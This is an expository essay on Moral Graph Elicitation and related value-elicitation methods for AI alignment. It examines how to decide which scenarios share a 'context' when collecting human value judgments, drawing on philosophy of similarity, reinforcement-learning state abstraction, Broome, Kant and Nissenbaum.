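# Deciding what counts as the same context when eliciting value judgments

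## What a context does in value elicitation

In AI alignment research, value elicitation means asking people which values should guide a model and turning their answers into something developers can train on. The answers depend on the situation people have in mind. Someone may want a chatbot to be blunt about a business plan and gentle about a bereavement, and a method that ignores the difference will mix up the two preferences. So some methods collect each judgment for a *context*, a description of the type of situation where the judgment should hold. Someone then has to decide which situations count as the same context.

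One trial shows how hard that can be, even for a single message. With funding from OpenAI, the Meaning Alignment Institute asked 500 Americans how ChatGPT should respond to contentious messages, and reported on the trial in *OpenAI x DFT* (October 2023). In one of the messages, the user writes "I am a Christian girl and am considering getting an abortion" and asks what to do.

A message like hers is a *scenario*, one concrete situation that a model faces. Suppose participants agree that the model should help her find people with more life experience to talk to. That leaves open whether it should do the same for a woman with no religion who asks about abortion, a Christian who is thinking about divorce, or anyone who writes in distress. Each answer moves the *context boundary*, the line between the scenarios that fall under a context and those that do not. The possible contexts overlap, since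 her message is an abortion question, a religious dilemma, and quite possibly a cry for help. The trial's designers give "When advising someone in distress" as an example of a context description. It mentions neither abortion nor Christianity, so a value that wins under it would also guide the reply to a man in distress after losing his job.

### Values cards and the moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe the method behind the trial, Moral Graph Elicitation, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They find words such as "honesty" too vague to steer a model. One honest person watches for a physical feeling that they don't fully endorse what they are saying, another for phrasings that a listener could misunderstand, and a third for the limits of the evidence behind a claim. These people behave differently, and a model told only to be honest would have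 to guess which of them to imitate.

The method records *attentional policies*, the things a person attends to when making a choice. Many are merely practical. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend will check that it is open, and will also look for a place that allows some intimacy. Only the second policy connects to something the person cherishes, and Klingefjord and colleagues keep only policies of that kind. They define a *value* as a set of such policies that people often use together "in a shared choice context", so the definition of a value already includes a context. A *values card* records the value in writing, with a title, a short summary and the list of policies. The card "Igniting Curiosity", which came from a question about parenting, lists moments when the user's eyes light up with interest, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the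 user towards their passions.

A pile of cards gives a model no way to choose among them. The *moral graph* links them by judgments about which value is wiser. Formally it has five parts, G = (S, C, U, V, E):

- S, the scenarios, which in the trial were user questions to a chatbot.
- C, the contexts, short text strings that each pick out a morally relevant aspect of a scenario.
- U, the users, meaning the people who take part.
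- V, the values, each on a card.
- E, the edges, each of which runs from one value to another that people judged wiser in a stated context.

Klingefjord and colleagues write the whole process as a function, (S, U) → (C, V, E), which takes scenarios and people and returns contexts, values and edges. In the trial, a language model wrote the context strings from the scenarios. Participants saw a context when they voted on an edge, but they were asked only whether a character had become wiser, and could answer yes, no or not sure. They could not use those answers to object that the context was too wide or too narrow.

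Klingefjord and colleagues are not quite consistent about what C contained. In the definition, C contains strings written by a model, and they show winning values for two different contexts within each scenario. Yet elsewhere they write that in their experiments "the context is simply the prompt". An earlier design post, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* (August 2023), tied every edge to a prompt, so the remark may be left over from that design. The difference affects how broadly the results apply, because an edge about people in distress is a claim about an enormous number of conversations rather than only the one girl's question in the prompt.

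### What "wiser" means

"Wiser" has a narrow meaning here. A person considers value A wiser than value B for context c if, once they learn to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B in c. This could be because A clarified what was really important about B, or because A adequately balances B against other important values.

In the parenting scenario, for example, a parent complains that their ten-year-old refuses to do homework and sits at the computer instead. When the issue was motivation, participants judged that moving from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" was a gain in wisdom, because both values aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity produces it more effectively. They did not rank curiosity against fostering a healthy family environment. Someone who moves between those two has decided that a different good matters, which Klingefjord and colleagues call a shift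 in focus.

The definition ends with "in c", so a judgment that holds in one context need not hold in another. A parent who no longer needs discipline as a guide to homework may still need it when the child keeps running into the road. "Igniting curiosity is wiser than inspiring discipline" is therefore incomplete. People can agree or disagree with it only once someone adds the context, and the wording of that context determines how much they are agreeing to.

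### Four places where context enters

Each participant picked one of three scenarios: the abortion question, the homework question, or a request to describe the weapons that the January 6th rioters used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the participant answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good the rule protects, ask for a story from the participant's own life, or ask about somebody the participant admires. This is a sensible way to get past slogans, but the personal story usually comes from a situation other than the chosen scenario. The interview is designed on the assumption that both situations involve the same kind of choice.

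In one published transcript, a participant sets her own limit on where a value applies. She began by calling abortion murder, and the chatbot eventually offered her a card named "Religious Adherence", on which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians but refused it for Muslims and Buddhists, whose faiths she considers false. The chatbot explained that the card would not guide interactions with all users and asked again. She replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her and ended the conversation. The printed card doesn't include her limit. Klingefjord and colleagues report that her value was placed in a branch of the graph where the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which the model should consider the individual's personal relationship with their faith. On its face, that covers any faith,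 which is roughly what she had declined to endorse.

GPT-4 grouped values that might be more and less wise versions of each other, then wrote short stories about a fictional person who moves from one to the other in a given context. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues describe an edge as a pair on which a majority agrees for a particular context. The Meaning Alignment Institute gives a stricter rule, which also drops a pair if a substantial minority thinks the other value is wiser, or if the answers are spread too evenly over the options. Under either rule, votes on the same two values in different contexts are counted separately unless someone merges the contexts and adds the votes together, which is called *pooling*. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the model's own leanings may affect the stories and that they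 do not know how far a convincing story can sway a voter.

To find the winning values for each context, the trial used PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links pointing to them. Each edge points from the value judged less wise to the one judged wiser, and a value scores high when many others point to it, especially if those also score high. So if Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks Carla's is wiser than hers, Alice's vote also raises the score of Carla's value.

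That chain holds only if Alice and Betty were judging in the same context. If Alice had distressed strangers in mind and Betty was thinking of teenagers with religious parents, Alice has said nothing about Betty's judgment. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume some transitivity. They support this by showing that participants mostly accepted where their own value was placed relative to one that others had voted wiser, but this is evidence for only a single step of the chain.

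To reply to a user, the model must find the part of the graph that applies, a step known as *context assignment*. In the demonstration, a conversation with a parent whose child does not want to take his Ritalin, GPT-4 generated context strings from the state of the conversation and matched them against the strings on the edges. The assigned context could change from one turn to the next. GPT-4 then fetched a winning card, reasoned about which attentional policies applied, and wrote the reply. None of the three scenarios had raised the topic of Ritalin, but context assignment can let judgments about those scenarios guide replies on a new topic. It can also apply a well-supported value in the wrong context, when the participants are no longer there to say that they meant something else.

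### The size of the trial

The institute recruited 500 participants through Prolific, an online service for finding research subjects, and matched them to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% got as far as a values card. After a model merged duplicate cards, the graph held 85 values and, according to the 2024 paper, 100 edges. The October 2023 report counted 71 potential edges with enough votes to consider, and the institute dropped two of them because people disagreed about the direction. With three stories each, the 500 participants could cast at most 1,500 votes, which had to cover every combination of two values and a context that the model proposed.

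When asked about the result, 89% of participants agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position relative to a wiser and a less wise neighbouring value. This is decent evidence that people accepted the edges around their own card, but weak evidence about the contexts, because a participant can think the order of three cards is fair without having considered how far the context on the edges extends.

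### Why write the contexts down at all?

Klingefjord and colleagues want contexts in the training target because they think much disagreement about values comes from people living in different circumstances. One person may be single in a city, while another has a family of twelve in a small town. Averaging their values loses the knowledge of which value works where. This also applies to roles, since parents and doctors learn values that do not follow from any general rule, such as bedside manner and informed consent for doctors. The Meaning Alignment Institute compares the guidance a model needs to case law, and doubts that a constitution (a short list of general principles by which a model judges its own answers) could cover so many situations.

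Contexts can also resolve apparent conflicts between values. If two values apply in different situations, both can stay in the graph. This is plausible for a fair number of disputes, but it also lets whoever writes the contexts hide a real disagreement by giving each side its own context. Limiting each value to its context may also make a model safer, because the model is less likely to push one value too hard everywhere. Klingefjord and colleagues admit, however, that it could still do so inside a context.

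They also consider a vaguer alternative. Developers could tell the model to check that its answers are "good", "wise" or "context appropriate", and rely on it to interpret those words correctly when it responds to a frightened teenager or an angry customer. They write that "This could work!" but object that nobody could audit the model, because nobody could know which values it was using. They also object that nobody could make sure it had the best values, rather than average ones or ones skewed by its training data.

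*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same three researchers and many others, also criticises plain-text instructions for being interpreted inconsistently. It grants that plain text is flexible, easy to update and open to people without technical training. But if a student asks a model instructed to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam, the model could provide them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain only the concepts. The instruction does not favour any of these, so the model has to interpret it afresh in each new context, which results in "uncontrolled variance in interpretation".

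The implicit approach is stronger than this suggests, partly because Moral Graph Elicitation also relies on a model's tacit sense of context. A language model writes the contexts, and a language model later decides which of them a conversation falls under. Klingefjord and colleagues say that models already extract moral contexts well, and the Meaning Alignment Institute suspected before the trial that models could judge "moral similarity" well. If they are right, this tacit sense is good enough to build on, and it may be good enough to use directly. It has presumably improved since the GPT-4 of 2023.

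The consistency complaint also applies to the graph. Values cards have structure, but a context is a short string of ordinary text, and "someone in distress" needs interpreting as much as "helpful" does. For example, it may be unclear whether the parent with the Ritalin problem is in distress or just tired. A finite list of contexts will also miss some situations, and Klingefjord and colleagues expect the graph to do poorly in situations very unlike any that humans have met. A model with a general instruction will at least attempt something there, though the result may be bad.

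The objection about auditing holds up best against all this. An outsider can read and dispute a context string and a retrieved card, even if a model chose both, but a model's tacit sense of the situation leaves no comparable record. Writing contexts down only half answers the worry about skewed values. Votes now decide which value wins within a context, but the model's training still influences which contexts exist and which one the Christian girl's message falls under.

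The trial does not show which approach produces better replies. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet fine-tuned a model on the graph when they published, and their survey compared their method with another way of collecting public input, in which people vote on short written statements. In a direct test, people would rate replies from a model that uses the graph and from the same model given only an instruction to answer wisely, without knowing which version wrote each reply.

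## Choosing a criterion for "the same context"

Anyone who writes contexts down needs a rule for when two scenarios share the same one. Similarity, the obvious criterion, is not enough by itself, because any two scenarios are alike in some way and so similarity gives no reason to prefer one grouping to another.

### Why similarity is not enough

Goodman (2020), in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, a French translation of his 1972 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", rejected several definitions of similarity. Requiring two things to share at least one property makes everything similar to everything else, while requiring them to share all their properties makes no two things similar. Goodman argued that counting shared properties doesn't work either, because every pair of things shares the same number.

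The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a version of this for predicates, phrases such as "is white" that are true of some things and false of others. He called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because by this count a duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other. Blumson sets out the proof in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, and three messages to a chatbot can illustrate it. The first is the Christian girl's question about abortion, the second is the same question from a woman with no religion, and the third is a Christian's question about divorce. The predicates "is about abortion" and "comes from a Christian" can be combined freely with "and", "or" and "not", but only eight combinations differ in which of these messages they are true of.

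| Predicate | Christian, abortion | No religion, abortion | Christian, divorce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is about abortion | yes | yes | no |
| Comes from a Christian | yes | no | yes |
| Exactly one of the two | no | yes | yes |
| At least one of the two | yes | yes | yes |
| Both | yes | no | no |
| Abortion, but not a Christian | no | yes | no |
| A Christian, but not abortion | no | no | yes |
| Neither | no | no | no |

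Every pair of messages shares exactly two predicates. In general, if there are n complete descriptions (here three, such as "about abortion and from a Christian"), any two things with different descriptions share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates. This is because a predicate amounts to a list of the complete descriptions it covers. A predicate that is true of both things must include both of their descriptions, and it can include or omit each of the other n − 2.

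The predicate "exactly one of the two" looks too contrived to count only because of the predicates chosen at the start. If we call a message "lopsided" when it has exactly one of the two features, and take "lopsided" and "is about abortion" as basic, then "comes from a Christian" becomes the contrived predicate, because it is true of a message when exactly one of the new basic pair is true of it. Goodman's "grue" is an artificial colour word that covers green things examined before a certain date and blue things otherwise, and logic alone cannot show that "green" is a better word. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, put his duckling in the same class as "grue".

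Anyone who still insists that only some predicates stand for real properties has to settle what counts as a property, which Quine (1969) observed is an unpromising job. The restriction can also easily be too strict. Blumson shows that if only complete descriptions count, no two different things share any property, so every pair again has the same degree of resemblance, this time zero. He prefers to keep all the properties and weight them by how important or natural they are.

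The weights decide how the messages are grouped. If faith counts for more than topic, the girl's message belongs with the Christian's question about divorce, and if topic counts for more, it belongs with the other question about abortion. But the weights reflect importance, which Goodman doubted was stable enough to rely on heavily. At an airport, a bystander may notice the colour and shape of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and the owner about where it is going. Goodman also imagines three glasses. The first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water coloured bright red with vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both are colourless, but a thirsty person needs to group the first with the third. Two messages with almost identical wording can differ in the same way if one contains a single fact that changes what good advice would be.

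Psychologists have made similarity more precise than Goodman thought possible. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, represented objects as sets of features and proposed that

s(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A)

where A and B are the features of a and b, f measures how much a set of features stands out, and θ, α and β are weights. Shared features raise the similarity and distinctive ones lower it. The list of things under comparison matters too. If a list contains only European countries, being European plays no part in people's judgments, but it starts to matter once a non-European country joins the list. A designer who looks only at questions about abortion could overlook the topic in the same way.

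Someone still has to supply the features and weights in Tversky's formula. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) cites research in which the weights vary with the stimulus context and the task, so two objects have no single degree of similarity. Using a separate similarity scale for each context is a good answer to Goodman for most purposes, but it doesn't help define contexts, because one would have to know the context before choosing the scale.

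A better approach is to ask what the grouping is for. Goodman notes that two performances are of the same symphony if both comply with the score, however different they sound. Whether two trials count as the same experiment depends on the theory under test. "Do that again" may mean swatting another fly or repeating a dance step. In each case people group events by particular features that serve a purpose, and overall likeness matters little.

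### Four criteria compared

A context is meant to let a judgment about one scenario guide the reply to another. Two scenarios could be assigned to the same context by one of four criteria: the same topic, the same winning value, the same ranking of values, or the same ranking for the same reasons.

Suppose a parent writes, "My ten-year-old refuses to do his homework. What should I do?" For illustration, give this message an invented ranking: "Igniting Curiosity" first, "Inspiring Discipline" second, and an invented card called "Protecting Rest" third. Curiosity beats discipline here because pressure has not worked on this child. Now compare three other messages, also with invented rankings:

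- "My ten-year-old has refused to do his homework since his grandfather died." Rest comes first, then curiosity, then discipline.
- "My ten-year-old refuses to practise the violin." Curiosity comes first, but rest comes second, since nobody obliges him to play.
- "My ten-year-old only does his homework when I shout at him." The ranking matches the original, but for a different reason. Pressure works on this child, and it is spoiling his relationship with his parent.

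| Compared with the original message | Same topic | Same winning value | Same ranking | Same ranking and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather died | yes | no | no | no |
| Violin | no | yes | no | no |
| Shouting | yes | yes | yes | no |

The criteria based on values run from strict to loose. Sharing a ranking and the reasons for it is stricter than sharing only the ranking, which is stricter than sharing only the winner. Topic doesn't fit in this order because it can be too broad and too narrow at once. It groups the bereaved boy with the merely reluctant one, and it separates homework from the violin even though the same value wins in both. However, anyone can apply it before collecting any values.

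If a model only ever retrieves the top card, scenarios with the same winner can share a context without making any reply worse. The ranking matters when the top card doesn't fit a particular conversation, or when the developers later withdraw that card and need the next one. The reasons for the ranking matter when the facts change. If the parents of both boys learn to insist calmly, discipline may now work as well as curiosity in the shouting case, because the only objection to it was the shouting. In the original case, pressure fails however calm the parent is, so the ranking stays the same.

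Moral Graph Elicitation collects little evidence about reasons. Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" in a way that allows for more than one reason, but the votes don't record which one a participant had in mind. Two scenarios could therefore produce identical votes for different reasons without anyone noticing.

### What a grouping has to preserve

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act from rewards, has a formal version of this choice. The agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to another state. Q*(s, a) is the total reward it can expect if it takes a in s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Most realistic problems have too many states to learn about one by one, so designers use a state abstraction, a function φ that assigns states to groups. The agent treats two states alike when φ(s₁) = φ(s₂).

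Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, classify such functions by what the states in a group must have in common. Four of their types, from loosest to strictest, require:

- the same best action;
- the same best action with the same value, so that the maximum of Q* over actions is equal;
- the same Q*(s, a) for every action;
- the same immediate rewards, and the same chances of moving into each other group.

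Grouping by best action resembles grouping by winning value. Requiring equal Q* for every action is stricter than requiring the same ranking of actions, because the distances between them must also match. Equal rewards and transitions come closest to "the same reasons", since the values of actions come from them.

Li, Walsh and Littman prove that an agent planning with any of the stricter groupings still finds an optimal policy, but an agent planning with groups based only on the best action may not. In a made-up conversation, a sad user could end up either relieved or in crisis, and patient listening is the best response in both states. A designer therefore merges the two. Earlier in the conversation, the chatbot must choose between a reply that tends to bring relief and one that tends to bring on a crisis. Both replies now lead to the same group, so the chatbot has no basis for choosing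 between them. If the designer had also required equal value, the two states would have stayed separate because their values differ.

So grouping situations by which value wins is reasonable for isolated replies but risky for a chatbot that plans several turns ahead. The analogy to reinforcement learning is also limited, because there the reward function fixes Q* before anyone groups states. In value elicitation, nobody has the values yet, and the contexts are supposed to help find them.

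### Differences that justify a preference

The philosopher John Broome faced a similar problem about outcomes in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His character Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But when the choice is between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular, which rational preferences are not supposed to be. Maurice can defend himself by saying that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome.

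If that move is always available, nobody's preferences are ever inconsistent, since one can split an outcome wherever a conflict appears. Broome's rule limits the splitting by counting two outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may split "home" by whether he turned down the mountains if avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference, but not by whether he turned them down on a Tuesday.

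An equivalent rule for contexts would separate two scenarios only if the difference between them justifies a different judgment about values. This would make it harder to hide a disagreement by giving each side its own context, because whoever writes the contexts would have to defend each split. A message's font would never justify a split, but a threat of violence against its writer nearly always would.

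The usual objection is that the rule puts value judgments into a description of the options that was supposed to be neutral. Broome accepts this. He thinks rationality sometimes requires a person to be indifferent between two options, which anyone who believes reason places no limits on preferences will deny. The problem is more awkward in value elicitation, because participants may disagree about these same judgments. The participant mentioned earlier accepted "Religious Adherence" for Christians but refused it for Muslims and Buddhists. To decide whether those are separate contexts, the designer must first decide whether the difference in faith justifies different treatment, and so must accept or reject her view before anyone has voted.

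### The circle between contexts and values

Using any criterion except topic is therefore circular, because the designer needs values to identify a context, and participants need a context to say which value is wiser. Moral Graph Elicitation has the same problem, since its definitions of "wiser" and "value" both refer to a context but don't explain when two choices share one.

*Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021), an earlier draft by one of the method's creators, offers a partial solution. It proposes asking people which contexts are common in their lives, such as socialising or difficult conversations, and then what they attend to most in each. Edelman adds that a person who really has an attentional policy knows a lot about where it applies. He values vulnerability, for instance, but doesn't try to be vulnerable when giving directions to a stranger, or with his father.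 People learn a value and its limits together, so an interviewer can ask about both. I think this is right for one person, but it does not settle how a designer should count ten people's votes together when each draws the limits of vulnerability differently.

A more general reply is that contexts and values can be revised in turn. One can start with rough contexts, collect values, redraw the contexts to fit them, and repeat until nothing changes. In an invented example that tests this procedure, ten people vote for the value that matters most in each of four messages.

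| Message | Faith | Autonomy | Medical facts | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian, abortion | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Christian, divorce | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| No religion, abortion | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| No religion, divorce | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose the designer starts with one context for Christians and one for people with no religion, and pools the votes in each. Faith wins the Christian context with 8 votes out of 20, and autonomy wins the other with 8. The procedure then moves any message that got more votes for the other context's winner than for its current context's winner. There are no such messages, so the procedure stops.

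Now suppose the designer starts with one context for abortion and one for divorce. Medical facts win the abortion context with 8 votes, and family wins the divorce context with 8. Again, no message moves. The same votes can therefore produce two stable results that share no winning value, and which one the designer gets depends only on the starting contexts.

Revision gets rid of some bad groupings. Suppose the designer starts by putting the Christian's abortion question with the non-religious divorce question, and the other two messages together. All four values then tie at 5 votes in both contexts. If chance breaks the ties in favour of faith in one context and autonomy in the other, the next round sorts the messages by religion. So a designer who revises will probably do better than one who doesn't. But a stable result is weak evidence that the contexts are right. It would be stronger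 evidence if several different starting points led to the same contexts, or if participants who saw the boundary agreed with it.

### The same difficulty in ethics and epistemology

Philosophers faced this problem long before value elicitation for chatbots. Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on a maxim, or principle of action, that they could will as a universal law. Someone who misleads a murderer about where a friend is hiding could describe the act as telling a lie, protecting a friend, or deceiving a murderer. Whether the maxim passes Kant's test may depend on which description is used. In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), Elizabeth Anscombe objected that the test is useless unless we stipulate which descriptions are relevant.

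Onora O'Neill replied in *Acting on Principle* (1975) that the agent's intention determines the description. The test applies to the principle a person is actually acting on, so she can't pass it by adding convenient details that played no part in her decision. This resembles Edelman's suggestion that whoever holds a value also knows where it applies. O'Neill's answer has a similar weakness, since people can be wrong about their own principles or flatter themselves.

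In epistemology, reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable type of process produced it. In "The Generality Problem for Reliabilism" (1998), Earl Conee and Richard Feldman point out that any particular process belongs to many types. A man who looks out of his window and comes to believe there is a maple tree outside is using vision, using vision in daylight, and identifying a tree by its leaves. These types differ in reliability, so until reliabilists say which type counts, they can't say whether his belief is justified. Conee and Feldman ask for a principled way to choose the type that also gives defensible verdicts and stays true to reliabilism.

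Juan Comesaña answered in "A Well-Founded Solution to the Generality Problem" (2006) that the relevant type is forming a belief that p on the basis of evidence e. He argued that every theory of justification needs some account of what a belief is based on, so reliabilists can use one too. Both he and O'Neill consider what the person relied on and leave out other facts about the situation.

For value elicitation, that suggests asking participants which facts in a scenario their judgment depended on. If a participant's judgment depended on the girl's distress but not on her religion, the context should include her distress and leave out her religion. The attentional policies on a values card already record some of this. The approach can draw distinctions too finely, though. If every detail of someone's evidence counts, each belief may end up with its own type. Likewise, if every detail a participant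 noticed counts, each scenario becomes a separate context with hardly any votes.

### Why "close enough" does not produce groups

A designer who gives up on exact criteria may settle for grouping two scenarios when they are close enough. If a parent writes, "My ten-year-old refuses to do her homework. Should I make her?", hardly anyone would want a new context for the same message about an eleven-year-old. But the age can be raised one year at a time until the daughter is twenty-two, and a parent who makes a ten-year-old do her homework is in a very different position from one who tries it with a twenty-two-year-old.

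A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between a and b and between b and c, it also holds between a and c. Groups that don't overlap need a transitive relation, and "close enough" isn't one. Blumson (2018), in *Two Conceptions of Similarity*, gives the conditions that any measure of distance δ must meet, including the triangle inequality:

δ(a, b) + δ(b, c) ≥ δ(a, c)

This limits the distance between a and c only to the sum of the two steps. If two scenarios match when they are at most t apart, a and c can be up to 2t apart. With t set at one year, ten matches eleven and eleven matches twelve, but ten does not match twelve.

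Being at zero distance is transitive, so it divides scenarios into separate groups as long as distance is the same in both directions. Some natural measures don't meet that condition. Blumson considers counting only the properties that the first thing has and the second lacks. A chickpea that is round and brown is then at zero distance from a macadamia nut that is round, brown and delicious, but the nut is at a distance of one from the chickpea. Similarly, "Should I get a divorce? My husband hits me" contains everything in "Should I get a divorce?", so a program that looked only for what the shorter message has and the longer one lacks would find no difference.

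Criteria that require two scenarios to have the same winning value, or the same ranking, are transitive, but they draw sharp lines. If the winning value changes somewhere between ages ten and twenty-two, two messages that differ by a single year must fall into different contexts, and few participants would defend that exact cutoff. Transitivity can fail if the designer allows for uncertainty by merging two ages whenever their votes don't differ by more than chance would explain. Sixteen may then match seventeen, and seventeen match eighteen, while sixteen and eighteen clearly differ. Letting contexts overlap is often more sensible, so that a message about a seventeen-year-old can draw on judgments about both children and adults.

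Even when every pair in a group is close enough, the whole group may have nothing in common. Goodman describes three discs, one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one yellow and red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Similarly, among messages from a widow in debt, a student in debt and a student whose mother has just died, each pair shares either debt, studying or bereavement. Clustering programs need a further rule, called a linkage rule, to decide whether such items belong together. If the program groups the messages, someone still has to write a context description for participants to vote on, and each of the three features applies to only two of the messages.

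## Writing the context description

Participants can't vote on a group of scenarios directly, so they vote on a description of it, usually a few words long. Both the participants and the model that later uses their votes must infer from those words which scenarios the context includes.

Klingefjord and colleagues give the model-written string "When advising someone in distress" as an example. The first half describes what the chatbot is doing, and the second half describes a morally significant aspect of the scenario. The string leaves out how bad the distress is, so a reader can't tell whether it covers a student who is nervous about an exam or only people in serious trouble.

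### One aspect of the prompt, or all of it

The paper describes its contexts both as strings like this one and as the prompts themselves, and a vote means something different in each case.

If a context is one aspect of a prompt, the Christian girl's message can fall under several contexts at once, each with its own winning value. Klingefjord and colleagues rely on this when they explain how to train a model on the graph. A user who asks for advice on a tough question may later begin to panic, and a different value may then apply. The two values don't conflict, because they apply to different moments of the conversation. The drawback is that a model decides which situations each context description covers, and participants can only guess its decision from a few words.

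If a context is the whole prompt, participants know what they are voting about because they can read it. But the trial then had only three contexts, and applying its votes to a fourth prompt requires an argument that the new prompt is similar in the relevant way. Votes about different aspects of a prompt also get mixed together. If one participant favours a value because the girl is distressed and another rejects it because she is religious, they will appear to disagree about a single question.

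The paper relies on both readings. Its argument that contexts make a model safer depends on clear boundaries. A single prompt has them, but the boundaries of "someone in distress" are much less clear. The demonstration with the Ritalin conversation, however, works only if strings also apply to prompts other than the ones they came from. A designer who wants strings to apply that broadly has to give up some of the safety that clear boundaries provide.

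One result supports the broader reading. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants a mix of cards from their chosen scenario and the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply in the chosen one. Participants picked 38.2% of the cards shown from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from the other two, so the values do not seem to have depended on the details of one prompt. But the program was more likely to show cards close in meaning to the participant's own value. Someone who cared about the girl's autonomy would tend to see whichever homework cards were also about autonomy. Participants were also asked about a whole scenario, so their answers can't show which context strings would match these values to the right new conversations.

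### Choice types

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* (2024) instead describes context by *choice type*, which names the kind of choice someone faces and leaves out the topic. This small language model, fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMa 3.1, marks parts of its replies with value tags that each pair a choice type with an attentional policy. In the institute's example, the choice type is "forbidden thrills", the policy is to attend to feelings of being fully alive and present in the moment, and the tagged text says that extreme sports can provide a rush of adrenaline. The same choice type could cover a question about drugs, an affair or shoplifting.

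The developers trained the model on synthetic conversations that began with harmful, heavy or exploratory questions. For each question, they used a stronger model to work out what kind of situation the user was in and what would be wise to attend to. They checked that someone could find these considerations meaningful in themselves, generated replies that took them into account, and trained the smaller model to tag the passages based on those considerations.

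In a post about WiseLLama, the Meaning Alignment Institute uses "value" to mean a situation combined with one or more such policies. The context is therefore part of the value itself, whereas in the moral graph it belongs to an edge and limits a comparison between two values. A tag shows which policy inspired a passage and in what kind of choice, but gives no reason to prefer that policy to another.

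Nobody voted on the choice types. The institute recruited 78 crowd workers to evaluate replies to new questions, and they found the model's replies more interesting and novel. The institute also reports that the model lectured users less, but doesn't regard the findings as conclusive. Because the workers evaluated replies, the study couldn't detect a badly named choice type that happened to produce a good reply.

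The idea goes back to Edelman's 2021 draft. In one example, he says something witty to colleagues. Before picking a quip, he had already made a bigger choice, to spend his attention looking for witty things to say, and that policy produced the options he chose from. In another, he used to choose teammates for their brilliance, efficacy and sense of play, until he noticed that he and one colleague were excited to take part in the same long-term trends. He now looks for that shared excitement first. This policy is for choosing a teammate, and presumably works as well for hiring a designer as for hiring an engineer.

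One way to decide whether two scenarios share a choice type is to ask whether a person who chooses well would look for the same things in both. This test works best when people agree about what to look for. A nurse and a priest who both advise the Christian girl may look for quite different things, and they could reasonably claim to be making different kinds of choices.

Edelman has kept the idea in his later work. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, an interview about the 2025 paper *Full-Stack Alignment*, he describes a value as a path of attention that someone reliably follows in a certain kind of choice, and again uses hiring as the example. The paper includes attentional policies in a wider programme that also covers markets and democratic institutions. Edelman and colleagues argue that people often decide by asking what is appropriate for their social role, and that applauding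 a performance shows appreciation only because a shared practice gives it that meaning. WiseLLama still seems to be the clearest published example of choice types, but *Full-Stack Alignment* gives designers a reason to consider describing contexts by role or practice instead.

### Describing the social setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a detailed account of social contexts to explain privacy. In "Privacy as Contextual Integrity" (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting where it occurs. A patient expects her doctor to send her test results to a specialist, but would be appalled if he sent them to her employer. For Nissenbaum, a context is a social setting, such as healthcare or education, with its own activities, roles, norms and purposes. She states a norm for a setting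 by specifying the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence.

Her theory is about information, so applying it to values in general extends it. A description in this style would state who is advising whom, in what capacity, and for what purpose. This includes the duties and expectations that come with a role, which a choice type tends to leave out. For example, "When telling someone bad news" covers both a doctor giving a diagnosis and a friend sharing gossip, although only the doctor has a duty of confidentiality.

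Describing contexts by practice also tends to be conservative, because existing practices supply the norms. Nissenbaum recognises this problem and allows people to criticise a practice by asking whether it serves the purposes of its setting. The greater difficulty for chatbots is that many conversations have no settled practice. The chatbot in the abortion scenario is not the girl's doctor, pastor or friend, and calling it any of these partly decides how it should reply.

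A topic is much easier to identify. Almost anyone can tell whether a message is about abortion, and a description based on topic keeps any facts specific to abortion. But it also covers a law student's essay question, which doesn't call for comfort or spiritual guidance.

### One prompt, described three ways

The table applies these forms to the message "I am a Christian girl and am considering getting an abortion". The practice form has two rows because it is unclear from the message which practice applies. The descriptions are invented, and so is the card "Medical Clarity", which directs attention to risks, deadlines and the available options. The other cards come from the trial. Matching cards to descriptions takes judgment, and nobody has tested these matches.

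| Form | Description | Cards it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | When someone asks about abortion | "Medical Clarity", "Informed Autonomy" |
| Choice type | When advising someone drawn to an option that their convictions may rule out | "Faith-anchored personal growth" |
| Practice (church) | When a church member asks for pastoral guidance | "Religious Adherence" |
| Practice (clinic) | When a patient asks a clinician about her options | "Informed Autonomy", "Medical Clarity" |

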